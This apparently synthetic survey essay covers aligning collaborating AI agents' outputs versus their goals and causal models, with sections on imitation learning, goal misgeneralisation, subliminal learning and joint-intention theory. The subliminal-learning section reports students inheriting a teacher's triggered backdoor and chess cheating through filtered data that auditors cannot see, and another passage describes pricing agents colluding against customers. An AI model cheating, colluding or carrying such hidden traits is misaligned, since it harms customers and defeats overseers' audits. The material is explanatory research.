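# Aligning the reasoning of collaborating AI systems versus aligning their observed behaviour

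## What collaborating AI systems can have in common

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that can affect what the others do or know, such as robots on a factory floor or several copies of one language model that divide up a programming job. To work together, the agents need to act in compatible ways. Designers can make the agents' actions and answers compatible without changing how each agent works internally, which is called output matching. They can also try to align the agents' reasoning. Reasoning alignment includes goal alignment, which is agreement on which outcomes matter and in what order, and model alignment, which is agreement on how the world works, especially on what causes what. It also includes compatible ways of drawing conclusions.

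Researchers disagree about whether cooperating agents should agree only in their outputs or also in the goals and models behind them. They disagree partly about the engineering effort involved and partly about how much anyone can know about the inner workings of someone else's program. Some of the evidence comes from human teams, or from teams of people and AI systems, and may not apply to teams made up only of AI systems.

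### Agents, goals and models

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes agents as systems that choose actions to reach some outcome and would act differently if they knew the consequences of their actions had changed. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits the description, since it changes its prices when demand shifts.

An agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions or messages. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g). At time t, the policy π takes the task g and the history h_t of observations and actions so far, and gives a probability for each possible action a_t. A policy completely describes the agent's outward behaviour but not how the agent gets from the history to the action, so two agents that work very differently internally can have the same policy.

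*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a simple goal as a set of desired states and a time for reaching them (now, at the next step, or eventually). Simple goals can be combined into larger ones, either in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal representation is whatever in the agent encodes such outcomes and their priority. It might be a line of text in the agent's instructions, or it might be spread through the weights of a neural network.

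"World model" is a looser term. Zhu notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens and colleagues define it more narrowly as an estimate, with an error of at most ε, of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this sense, the robot's world model includes an estimate of the chance that tightening a given bolt will work.

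Any two of an agent's policy, goal and world model determine the third. Planning computes a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that one can also recover the world model from the policy and the goals, provided the agent is competent at goals with more than one step. Recovering the world model requires observing the agent's behaviour under many goals, and identifying the goal requires observing its behaviour in several environments.

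A causal model contains more than a predictive one. Suppose the robot's machine runs hot 10 per cent of the time and a warning lamp glows exactly then. In one model, the heat makes the lamp glow; in another, the lamp causes the heat. Both give "hot and lit" a probability of 10 per cent and "cool and dark" 90 per cent, so observation alone cannot distinguish them, but an intervention can. An intervention, which Richens and Everitt write as do(X = x), sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. If an electrician cuts the lamp's wire, the first model still predicts a hot machine 10 per cent of the time, while the second predicts that the machine will never run hot again.

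A causal model gives each variable a probability that depends on its direct causes. Intervening on a variable removes that dependence and leaves the other variables' probabilities, given their direct causes, unchanged. A causal model therefore predicts the effects of every intervention, whereas a merely predictive world model may not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan optimally for its goals without determining this.

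### Language-model agents and fully cooperative tasks

Most current interest is in agents that run on large language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a model plus a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. The agent repeatedly plans, acts and observes. "Planning" here means producing outputs that people would associate with planning in a human, and words like "belief" and "goal" should be understood in the same limited sense.

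*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes teams of language model agents that split a task, take on specialised roles and send each other messages. It reports that several leading laboratories now offer such teams for coding. Outside coding, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The agents mostly came into contact by accident, through a shared document or calendar.

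Language-model agents complicate the question of sharing because their goals and world models aren't stored in separate, identifiable parts. Zhu explains that a network trained to predict text may pick up an implicit model of the world, because text describes many events, actions and their consequences. But in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, a research agenda for human-AI teams, Jain and Khurana (2026) observe that such agents typically lack a persistent, structured world model, or an explicit representation of goals, that anyone could inspect and revise. A designer who wants two of these agents to share a causal model must therefore first extract or write one.

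The standard setting for research on teamwork between AI systems is the fully cooperative task. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes this as a task in which all agents receive the same reward, but each sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions from that. Together, the agents' individual policies form the joint policy. The shared reward removes conflicts of interest, but finding the best joint policy can still be very hard. This takes time polynomial in the size of the system when every agent sees the full state, but when agents have only local views, the worst-case time grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential.

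"Fully cooperative" thus describes only the reward. In *Cooperation as a Black Box*, Nandi and Eliott (2025) warn that observers tend to attribute intent or even moral alignment to agents that merely maximise the same reward.

### From outputs to internal states

Put two of the maintenance robots on the same factory floor. From the outside in, they could share the following.

1. Outputs: the robots take compatible actions or give the same diagnosis, and the designer needs only to observe and score what they do.
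2. Public commitments: one robot announces that it will fetch the engineer and a record holds it to that, which requires a common message format and a log both sides can consult.
3. Plans: each robot passes on the steps it will take next, so the designer needs access to a written plan, and some reason to think the robot acts on it.
4. Goals: both robots put saving the machine ahead of finishing the shift, which the designer can arrange by having access to their instructions or their reward.
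5. Causal models: both robots represent heat as the cause of the lamp's glow, and for this the designer needs either an explicit model that both consult or a way to reach and correct the implicit ones.
6. Internal states: one robot's network hands the numbers it has computed directly to the other's, so the designer must reach into both running networks and make the numbers of one usable by the other.

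These kinds of agreement are ordered by how accessible they are, not by how valuable they are. Agreement on the inner kinds doesn't guarantee agreement on the outer ones. For example, two robots with the same goal and the same causal model can still block each other in a doorway by stepping to the same side.

How deep a designer can work depends mostly on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments where no one has authority over all participants. A single organisation can set every agent's objectives and permissions, and if it also hosts the models, it can work at any depth on the list. An organisation that rents a model through an interface usually cannot reach the model's internal states. When agents from different organisations collaborate,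 they are often opaque to each other. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), over 100 companies support the Agent2Agent protocol, which allows for this opacity. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the protocol does not describe what a partner does inside its own process.

### How deep the agreement should go

On one view, designers should align only behaviour, because outsiders can check nothing else. Researchers on communication languages for software agents made this argument in the 1990s. They held that a standard is of little use unless someone can tell which side broke the rules when an interaction fails, and no one can tell this for rules about beliefs or intentions. Two programs can store identical entries in a data structure for beliefs and still act differently because the rest of their code differs. Requiring particular internal representations also excludes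 developers who build agents in other ways.

Current practice leans the same way. *Communication to Completion* (2025), which applies the idea of shared mental models in human teams to language-model agents, notes that most evaluations score whether the outcome is correct, with less attention to the process that led to it. However, behavioural tests may also reveal something about an agent's internals. The method Richens and colleagues use to recover a world model needs only the agent's policy, so it works even when the network's weights are private.

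Others worry that agreement without common reasons fails in new situations. Jain and Khurana want human-AI teams to move from aligning behaviour to jointly building and revising models of the world and of goals, partly because different world models can produce identical behaviour on finite data. For example, the two robots may act alike for years despite holding opposite views of the lamp. When the electrician cuts the wire, one robot keeps checking the temperature while the other treats the machine as safe.

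The strongest theoretical support comes from Richens and Everitt, who proved that any agent able to do well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, and that the approximation becomes exact as the agent's decisions become optimal. The theorem concerns one agent at a time, in tasks where the agent's decision does not alter the environment, so it doesn't quite prove that teams need a shared causal model. If both robots were that adaptable, each would arrive at the true model, and so at the other's, without anyone aligning them. Deliberate model alignment has more to offer agents that are competent but not that robust, which is probably most of them. It is hard to say how much more from Jain and Khurana's agenda, which reports no experiments.

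A team may also need far less than full agreement. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees the data, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. They know different things and may disagree, but they have to understand their differences well enough to coordinate, and the goals, plans, dependencies and responsibilities have to be clear enough to act on. Because tracking a partner's entire world model is unrealistic, Jain and Khurana similarly propose "local alignment", which covers only the entities, mechanisms and goals currently involved.

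This is attractive for teams of AI systems too, but the support for it there is mostly analogy. Lindley and colleagues draw on earlier research, two qualitative studies of teams and their own experience at work, and present the cases as illustrations. They cite one result about AI agents, from Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that giving agents files of background context raised costs and did not generally improve their success. This suggests that sharing information is not enough to create a common basis for action. It is also unclear who decides which part of a model the task involves, since a task description could easily leave out a detail like the lamp's wiring.

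Considering who built the agents resolves some of this disagreement. A company that builds the whole team can require a particular causal model, but it can hardly require one of agents built by someone else. The remaining question is a factual one about how often each team will meet situations that its tests did not cover.

### Agreement and correctness

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means a fit between an AI system's goals and what people want, but goal alignment and model alignment, as defined above, are relations between agents. Agents can be aligned with each other in both ways and still be wrong. If both robots believe the lamp causes the heat, both will want to cut the wire, and the machine will burn out even though their actions, plans and models agree perfectly.

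This kind of agreement can arise easily. Reid and colleagues point out that developers often start many agents from a single specification, so the same flaw appears in all of them and they fail together. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* mentions cross-checking between agents as a way to reduce individual errors, but a checker with the same false model will pass the error along.

The danger also shows in the objective that Jain and Khurana sketch for an assistant working with a human expert:

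J ≈ E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected task reward rₜ, summed over time, with γ discounting later rewards. The quantities d_W and d_G measure how far apart the partners' world models and goals are, and the weights λ_W and λ_G set how heavily each difference is penalised. Both penalties are zero when the partners' models and goals match, even if the models are false or the goals bad. An assistant could score well on them by adopting whatever the expert believes. Jain and Khurana recognise this problem and ask that the assistant contest the expert's view when the evidence is against it, but in the formula only the reward depends on anything outside the pair.

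Two accurate models of the same machine cannot contradict each other, so systems whose models are correct will also agree. Goals can conflict even when each is defensible, as when one robot puts speed first and another puts caution first. A shared goal can also be a bad one. Two pricing agents that receive their joint profit as a single reward are fully cooperative in the technical sense, but they may do best by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

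## Training agents to match outputs, and what this leaves undetermined

The most direct way to make two agents behave alike is to train one on what the other does. Researchers call this imitation learning when the learner copies an expert's demonstrations, and distillation when a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. In both cases, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make an average as small as possible:

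L(θ) = E_{s ~ d} [ D( π*(· | s), π_θ(· | s) ) ]

Here π* is the teacher's policy, π_θ is the student's, and d is the distribution of situations s in the training data. D measures how far apart the two policies are in a given situation. It can be as simple as 0 if they choose the same action and 1 if they don't. For language models, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). D is then usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ π*(a | s) log[π*(a | s) / π_θ(a | s)], which is zero only when both models give every token the same probability. The student can learn from the teacher's full probabilities or just from the tokens the teacher picked.

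The formula has no term for why the teacher acted as it did, and none for situations outside d.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher in a fraction ε of the situations the teacher meets, and a task takes T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The student's first mistake can take it somewhere the teacher never went. Training gave it no guidance there, so it may go wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t has a probability of roughly ε and costs at most T − t + 1, which puts the expected extra cost at up to about ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1). That sum grows with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

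J(π_θ) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, compared with 0.1 if every mistake cost only a single step. Some tasks really do show quadratic growth, so the bound isn't just pessimism.

Their remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the student act and asks the expert what it would have done in the situations the student reached. The student then retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε, with ε now measured in situations that the students produce. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small when a mistake is easy to undo, as when a robot drives down the wrong corridor and can turn round. If the mistake can't be undone,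 as when a robot breaks the only spare part, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives similar guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models.

In a team, each agent's situation depends partly on what its partner does. A robot that learned by imitation beside a slow partner can match its teacher perfectly and still fail beside a fast one, because the new partner creates situations that were not in its training data. Interactive correction helps here only if the expert can also watch the robot work with the fast partner.

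### One behaviour, many goals

Now suppose the imitation succeeds completely. The student still need not have the teacher's goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the best policy stays the same when the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ changes to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ discounts later rewards and Φ is any function that gives each state a number.

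Suppose a repair robot is at its dock, with γ = 0.9. It can drive straight to the faulty machine and patch it for a reward of 5, or first go to the workshop for parts, which earns nothing, and then repair the machine properly for 10. The workshop route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot takes it. Let Φ be 20 in the workshop and 0 everywhere else.

| Move | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
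| Dock to machine (quick patch) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dock to workshop | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Workshop to machine (full repair) | 10 | −20 | −10 |

Under R′ the workshop route is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9, and the quick patch 5. Yet anyone reading the two reward functions would take them for different goals, because the original rewards the repair, while R′ rewards visiting the workshop and penalises the repair. In general, the added terms don't change which route is best, because they cancel along any path, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

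On its own, this ambiguity is fairly harmless. The terms cancel however the building is laid out, so the two robots would still make the same choices if someone moved the workshop. They would choose differently if both looked only one step ahead, because R would then give a higher reward for the quick patch (5 against 0) and R′ for the workshop (18 against 5).

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other transformation of the reward, apart from rescaling, may change which policy is best unless one assumes more about the environment. Such a change can leave behaviour in the training environment the same. If the reward for the quick patch rises from 5 to 8, the robot still goes to the workshop, because 9 is more than 8. But if the workshop route then takes two more steps, its value falls to 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The original robot still fetches the parts,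 because 7.29 is more than 5, but the altered one now patches the machine.

All this assumes that the agents plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into policies, so the observed policy is π = p(R). Any reward function then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. A pair that looks less contrived combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does. Reversing the sign of that reward and making the planner pick the worst action instead of the best produces the same behaviour.

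Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the sensible pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and the pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one. Their argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly, but it's hard to see a natural choice that would make the sensible pair the simplest.

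That result concerns inferring human preferences. For AI systems, it matters less when a designer knows the planner, as with a chess program whose search procedure is in the code. Language-model agents have no separate planner to inspect. In practice, the worry is also more ordinary than an agent that consistently pursues the opposite of its goal. If a robot rarely checks a machine's temperature, its partner can't tell from that alone whether the robot plans badly or gives little weight to preventing overheating. A better planner would fix only the first problem.

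### One behaviour, two causal models

Suppose an alarm and a fault each occur half the time. Both are present with probability 0.45, both are absent with the same probability, and each occurs without the other with probability 0.05. One agent believes that the alarm causes the fault, perhaps by triggering a violent emergency stop, while a second believes that the fault causes the alarm. When the alarm sounds without anyone setting it off, both agents put the chance of a fault at 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

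Then a technician sets the alarm off by hand, and both agents can see this. The first agent assumes that the alarm causes faults however it starts, so its estimate of the chance of a fault stays the same. The second agent doesn't treat an alarm set off by hand as evidence of a fault, so its estimate returns to the base rate of 0.5. Each agent stops the machine when its estimate exceeds 0.7.

| Situation | Agent 1: alarm causes fault | Agent 2: fault causes alarm |
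|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds by itself | 0.9, stops | 0.9, stops |
| Alarm stays silent by itself | 0.1, runs | 0.1, runs |
| Technician sets the alarm off | 0.9, stops | 0.5, runs |
| Technician switches the alarm off | 0.1, runs | 0.5, runs |

As with the hot machine and its warning lamp, more ordinary data can't reveal the difference, and neither can training one agent on the other's full probabilities instead of its actions. In the last row, the agents hold quite different beliefs but still act alike, so even an intervention reveals the disagreement only when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

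A threshold of 0.7 makes sense if stopping the machine costs 70 and running it with a fault costs 100. If faults do cause the alarm, the first agent's mistake costs an average of 20 per hand test, because it stops the machine at a cost of 70 when running it would have cost 50 on average.

Training could include the hand tests, and methods for recovering an agent's causal model from its behaviour depend on varying the environment in this way. But if only one training situation in a thousand is a hand test, disagreeing on every hand test raises a student's average rate of disagreement by only 0.001, so training does little to correct this.

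Something similar holds inside neural networks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the internal features of teachers and students with identical architectures on three benchmarks. Feature alignment varied across the benchmarks and could be low even when teacher and student started from the same initial weights. Features aren't causal models, but the result weakens the assumption that a student that copies its teacher's answers also copies how the teacher reaches them.

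### Goal misgeneralisation

Something similar to the repair robot's hidden preference for quick patches has appeared in real experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent earns a high reward in training and still acts capably in a new environment, but earns little reward there because it appears to pursue a different goal. This can happen when pursuing a proxy also achieves the intended goal throughout training, but not later.

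*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in video games generated by a program. In the best-known case, agents learned to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still skilfully dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. More varied training levels reduced the problem because they helped the agents distinguish the coin from its usual location.

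*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, where the agent becomes incompetent in the new setting. The difference matters for model alignment because a more accurate model of the world should make an agent less incompetent, but it helps an agent that has learned the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

Training usually maximises expected reward over many environments, so rare environments where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the goal have little effect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that instead minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent earned in an environment and the most it could have earned. An environment where the agent does badly then affects training however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation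 can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, but they didn't always find a policy that met the theorem's condition.

These experiments involve single agents. In a team, one agent could learn to seek the coin and another to seek the end of the level, and the two could cooperate without error until someone moved the coin.

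### Subliminal learning

So far, matching outputs has copied too little, but it can also copy things nobody meant to copy. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated and varied the main experiment. They instructed the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it continue short sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format. Then they trained a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction about cats, and asked it 50 versions of the favourite-animal question.

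The results depended on the training method. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student that could change all its weights named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one trained with the smallest low-rank adapter named it 87 per cent of the time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is built from a few directions, and the number of directions is its rank.

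Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA, because it peaked at middle ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. Feng and colleagues found that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Training all the weights also transferred it strongly when the data contained 500,000 different sequences.

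The effect is therefore real but fragile. Nief and colleagues also found that a student's acquired preference for wolves depended on its instructions. It named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, compared with 12.9 per cent with no instructions and 8.9 per cent before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reported meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the opinion that AI is superior to humans.

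#### Why teacher and student need a common base

Transfer depends heavily on whether the models share a base. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that in the original work, a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different bases.

The original theorem explains why the base matters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core in a few lines. Teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the matched outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and the student's first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ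 is

Δᵀ Jᵀ J Δ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student's first step cannot lead away from the teacher. If the teacher's change shows up in the matched outputs at all, the step leads partly towards the teacher, whatever the training data are about. Everything the teacher learned is in Δ, including its fondness for cats. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the difference between the two models consists mostly of things the teacher never learned, and the approximation breaks down anyway.

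The theorem covers one small step near the starting point, and Zhang and Chen stress that it doesn't guarantee anything about the rest of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens later, using small networks and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, with only random noise as input.

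Over 100 runs, the students then read real digits with an average accuracy of 55.28 per cent, against about 10 per cent for guessing. The training steps pointed towards better digit reading 78 per cent of the time, but only very slightly (the average cosine similarity was 0.0075). When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, but the students copied the teacher's extra outputs just as well as before. Two students can therefore match a teacher equally closely on the outputs being checked even though only one has acquired the teacher's hidden ability.

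*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains the link by the layers that the extra outputs and the digit scores share. In a simplified one-step case, copying the extra outputs changes the digit scores by MMᵀ times the change that would have reduced the teacher's own error, for some matrix M. A change of this form can never work against the teacher's task, and it takes this form because the teacher and student start with the same weights.

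Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete account for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the numbers have little effect on a student with a different base model.

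#### What else can pass from teacher to student

Dubiński and colleagues show that a teacher can pass on more than a harmless preference for an animal. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on number sequences from that teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, the researchers steered a teacher towards cheating in a chess environment. A student trained only on that teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the unmodified model.

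A new skill was harder to pass on. The teacher learned an arbitrary mathematical function and could account for 92 per cent of the variation in the function's outputs. A student trained on the teacher's token probabilities for word lists and everyday answers accounted for 38 per cent. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher chose learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function.

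How much a student picks up from its teacher also depends on which outputs it copies. Zhang and Chen trained image classifiers on both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students copied only the teacher's digit outputs. Small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, picked up practically none of the confusion, but a narrow fully connected network picked up about 41 per cent of it.

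These results don't show that distilling from a different model family using ordinary text is safe. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of its objectives, and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science questions, and Tang and Yen trained smaller models on only the correct answers. They then tested the smaller models on decisions where business goals conflicted with human safety. One of these models, Granite-4.1-8B, avoided harm in 51.5 per cent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher, and in 28.1 per cent after learning from the risk-accepting one. Transfer from a second family of teachers was weaker and less consistent.

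This may work differently from the number experiments, since ordinary prose has more room for faint traces of an attitude. Part of the signal was in the roughly 2 per cent of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving those positions out of training reduced Granite's gap from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Transfer also occurred in a test of on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them, though the gap was smaller.

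A team built from copies of one base model automatically meets the main condition for subliminal learning. If its designer trains every member on the best performer's logs, they may all acquire that agent's unexamined preferences along with its skill, and so become more aligned with each other on a goal nobody chose. Reading the logs before training may not reveal these preferences. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied agents that learned from records of another agent's work after a filter had removed suspicious examples. One possibility it raises is that the selection of records left after filtering transmits the first agent's traits. If so, an auditor could check every remaining record and find no sign of them.

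## Which goals and beliefs agents must share to act together

Two agents with the same goal may still fail to act together, because each also has to rely on what the other does about that goal. From the late 1980s, philosophers and AI researchers tried to define which goals and beliefs the members of a group must share to count as acting jointly. Their results describe what a team of idealised agents with explicit beliefs and intentions needs, and don't predict how language models will behave.

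### The convoy

In *On Acting Together* (1990), Levesque, Cohen and Nunes begin by distinguishing a convoy from ordinary traffic. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate through signs and the rules of the road, but few people would call them a team. In the convoy, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this. Some earlier accounts treated these conditions as enough for joint intention.

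This arrangement stops being enough once one driver can learn something privately. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up his intention to lead her there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. If B recognises the street, her goal is complete, and she may pull over without A knowing why.

The convoy can break up even if neither of these things happens. When A makes an odd turn, B may wrongly conclude that he is lost and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may assume that she now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would wait for her, B may not dare to stop if she doesn't know that. The drivers can also misunderstand each other at every further level of belief about belief. Their intentions match throughout, but they have no rule for what to do when their beliefs about the goal diverge.

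### Persistent, weak and joint goals

Levesque and colleagues build such a rule in steps, beginning with a single agent. Agent x has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, if three things are true:

- x believes that p is false at present.
- x wants p to become true at some point.
- x keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p can never become true, or that q no longer holds.

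This definition can't be extended to a pair just by treating the pair as one agent and replacing "believes" with "mutually believe". Suppose x alone discovers that p is impossible. It must drop the goal, so the pair no longer have a mutual goal. But the definition required the mutual goal to last until they mutually believed p to be impossible, and they don't believe that yet, so they never had a joint goal at all. Letting the goal lapse whenever mutual belief lapses is no better, because any doubt about a partner would then dissolve the team.

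The solution is a weaker kind of goal that survives a private discovery. Agent x has p as a weak goal, relative to its partner y, in any of these cases:

- x doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- x believes that p is true, and wants this to become a mutual belief.
- x believes that p can never become true, and wants this to become a mutual belief.

A joint persistent goal is then

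JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) ∨ MB(never p) ∨ MB(¬q)]

where MB stands for mutual belief, MG(p) is mutual belief that both agents want p, and WMG(p) is mutual belief that both have p as a weak goal. In words, the agents mutually believe that p is still false and that both want it. Until they mutually believe that the matter is closed, they can also count on each other either to pursue p or to be trying to report what became of it.

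It follows that a joint persistent goal gives each agent an individual persistent goal. As long as agent x doesn't believe that p is true or impossible, x and y can't mutually believe it either, so x still has p as a weak goal. The only form of weak goal open to x in that case is wanting p. Agent x therefore can't drop p merely because it suspects that y has dropped it.

Second, an agent that privately learns that p is true or impossible acquires a new persistent goal of making this mutually believed. The joint goal ends at that moment, since one party has given it up, but that party still has a duty to inform the other. In the convoy, B must signal when she recognises the street.

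The proof assumes that x won't change its mind and that the agents can always reach mutual belief, which is a strong assumption on an unreliable network. Agents can partly address this through the reason q. For example, q can include an expiry date, after which both agents are free of the commitment whatever has happened to p.

### What the agents have to communicate

Levesque and colleagues define a joint intention as agents' joint commitment to carry out an action while mutually believing, throughout, that they are doing it. Mutual belief usually takes communication, so the theory predicts that team members will signal at the start ("Ready"), give small confirmations along the way ("Uh-huh"), signal when one agent's turn ends, and report at the finish. The theory also explains why contracts normally name something to deliver. A contract just to think about something would be odd, because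 the other party could never tell whether anyone had fulfilled it.

One consequence is that an agent must keep working even if it suspects that its partner is about to call off the task, which looks wasteful. Levesque and colleagues defend this by arguing that the partner has a duty to say so if the work is futile, and that a team whose members quit at the first suspicion would achieve very little. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe the general tradeoff: agents accept some overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

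Agents can also form a team by exchanging messages. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen (1996) define a request so that the sender commits itself by making it. If x asks y to do a job, x adopts the goal that y do it and must tell y if the job becomes pointless. If y confirms, it takes on matching commitments, and the two now have a joint persistent goal. If y refuses, x is released from its duties to y. Once y reports that it has finished and x believes it, both drop the goal, but neither is fully released from its commitments until they mutually believe that the job is done.

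These accounts of joint action depend on sincerity. Smith and Cohen assume that no agent wants another to believe something false. Levesque and colleagues concede that if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if the other thinks there is. Their theory defines a true commitment but offers no test for recognising one. Munindar Singh later objected that outsiders can't verify such mental states.

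### SharedPlans

Joint commitment to a goal leaves the method open, and two committed agents could choose methods that undo each other's work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, therefore require agreement on a recipe, meaning a set of smaller actions and constraints that together amount to doing the whole. In their theory of SharedPlans, the members of a group:

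- mutually believe in a recipe, which may still be incomplete
- each intend that the group carry out the activity, and that the others succeed in their parts
- have an individual or shared plan for each part.

Their main example is a dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. Kate needs a recipe for the appetiser, but Dan doesn't have to know it. He only has to believe that there is some recipe Kate can use, and that she has a plan based on one. These beliefs are separate, since Dan might think that Kate can make the appetiser but that she doubts she can. For the dessert, both need to know the recipe.

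Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Dan intends to make the lasagne, so he has to work out how. Kate intends that Dan be able to make it, so she avoids plans that would get in his way. If there is only one lasagne pan, she won't use it for the appetiser. If she intended only that the two of them make dinner, she could still use the pan, because Dan could cook spaghetti instead. Her intention also leads her to consider helping Dan, for example by fetching his child if having to do so himself would keep him from starting to cook.

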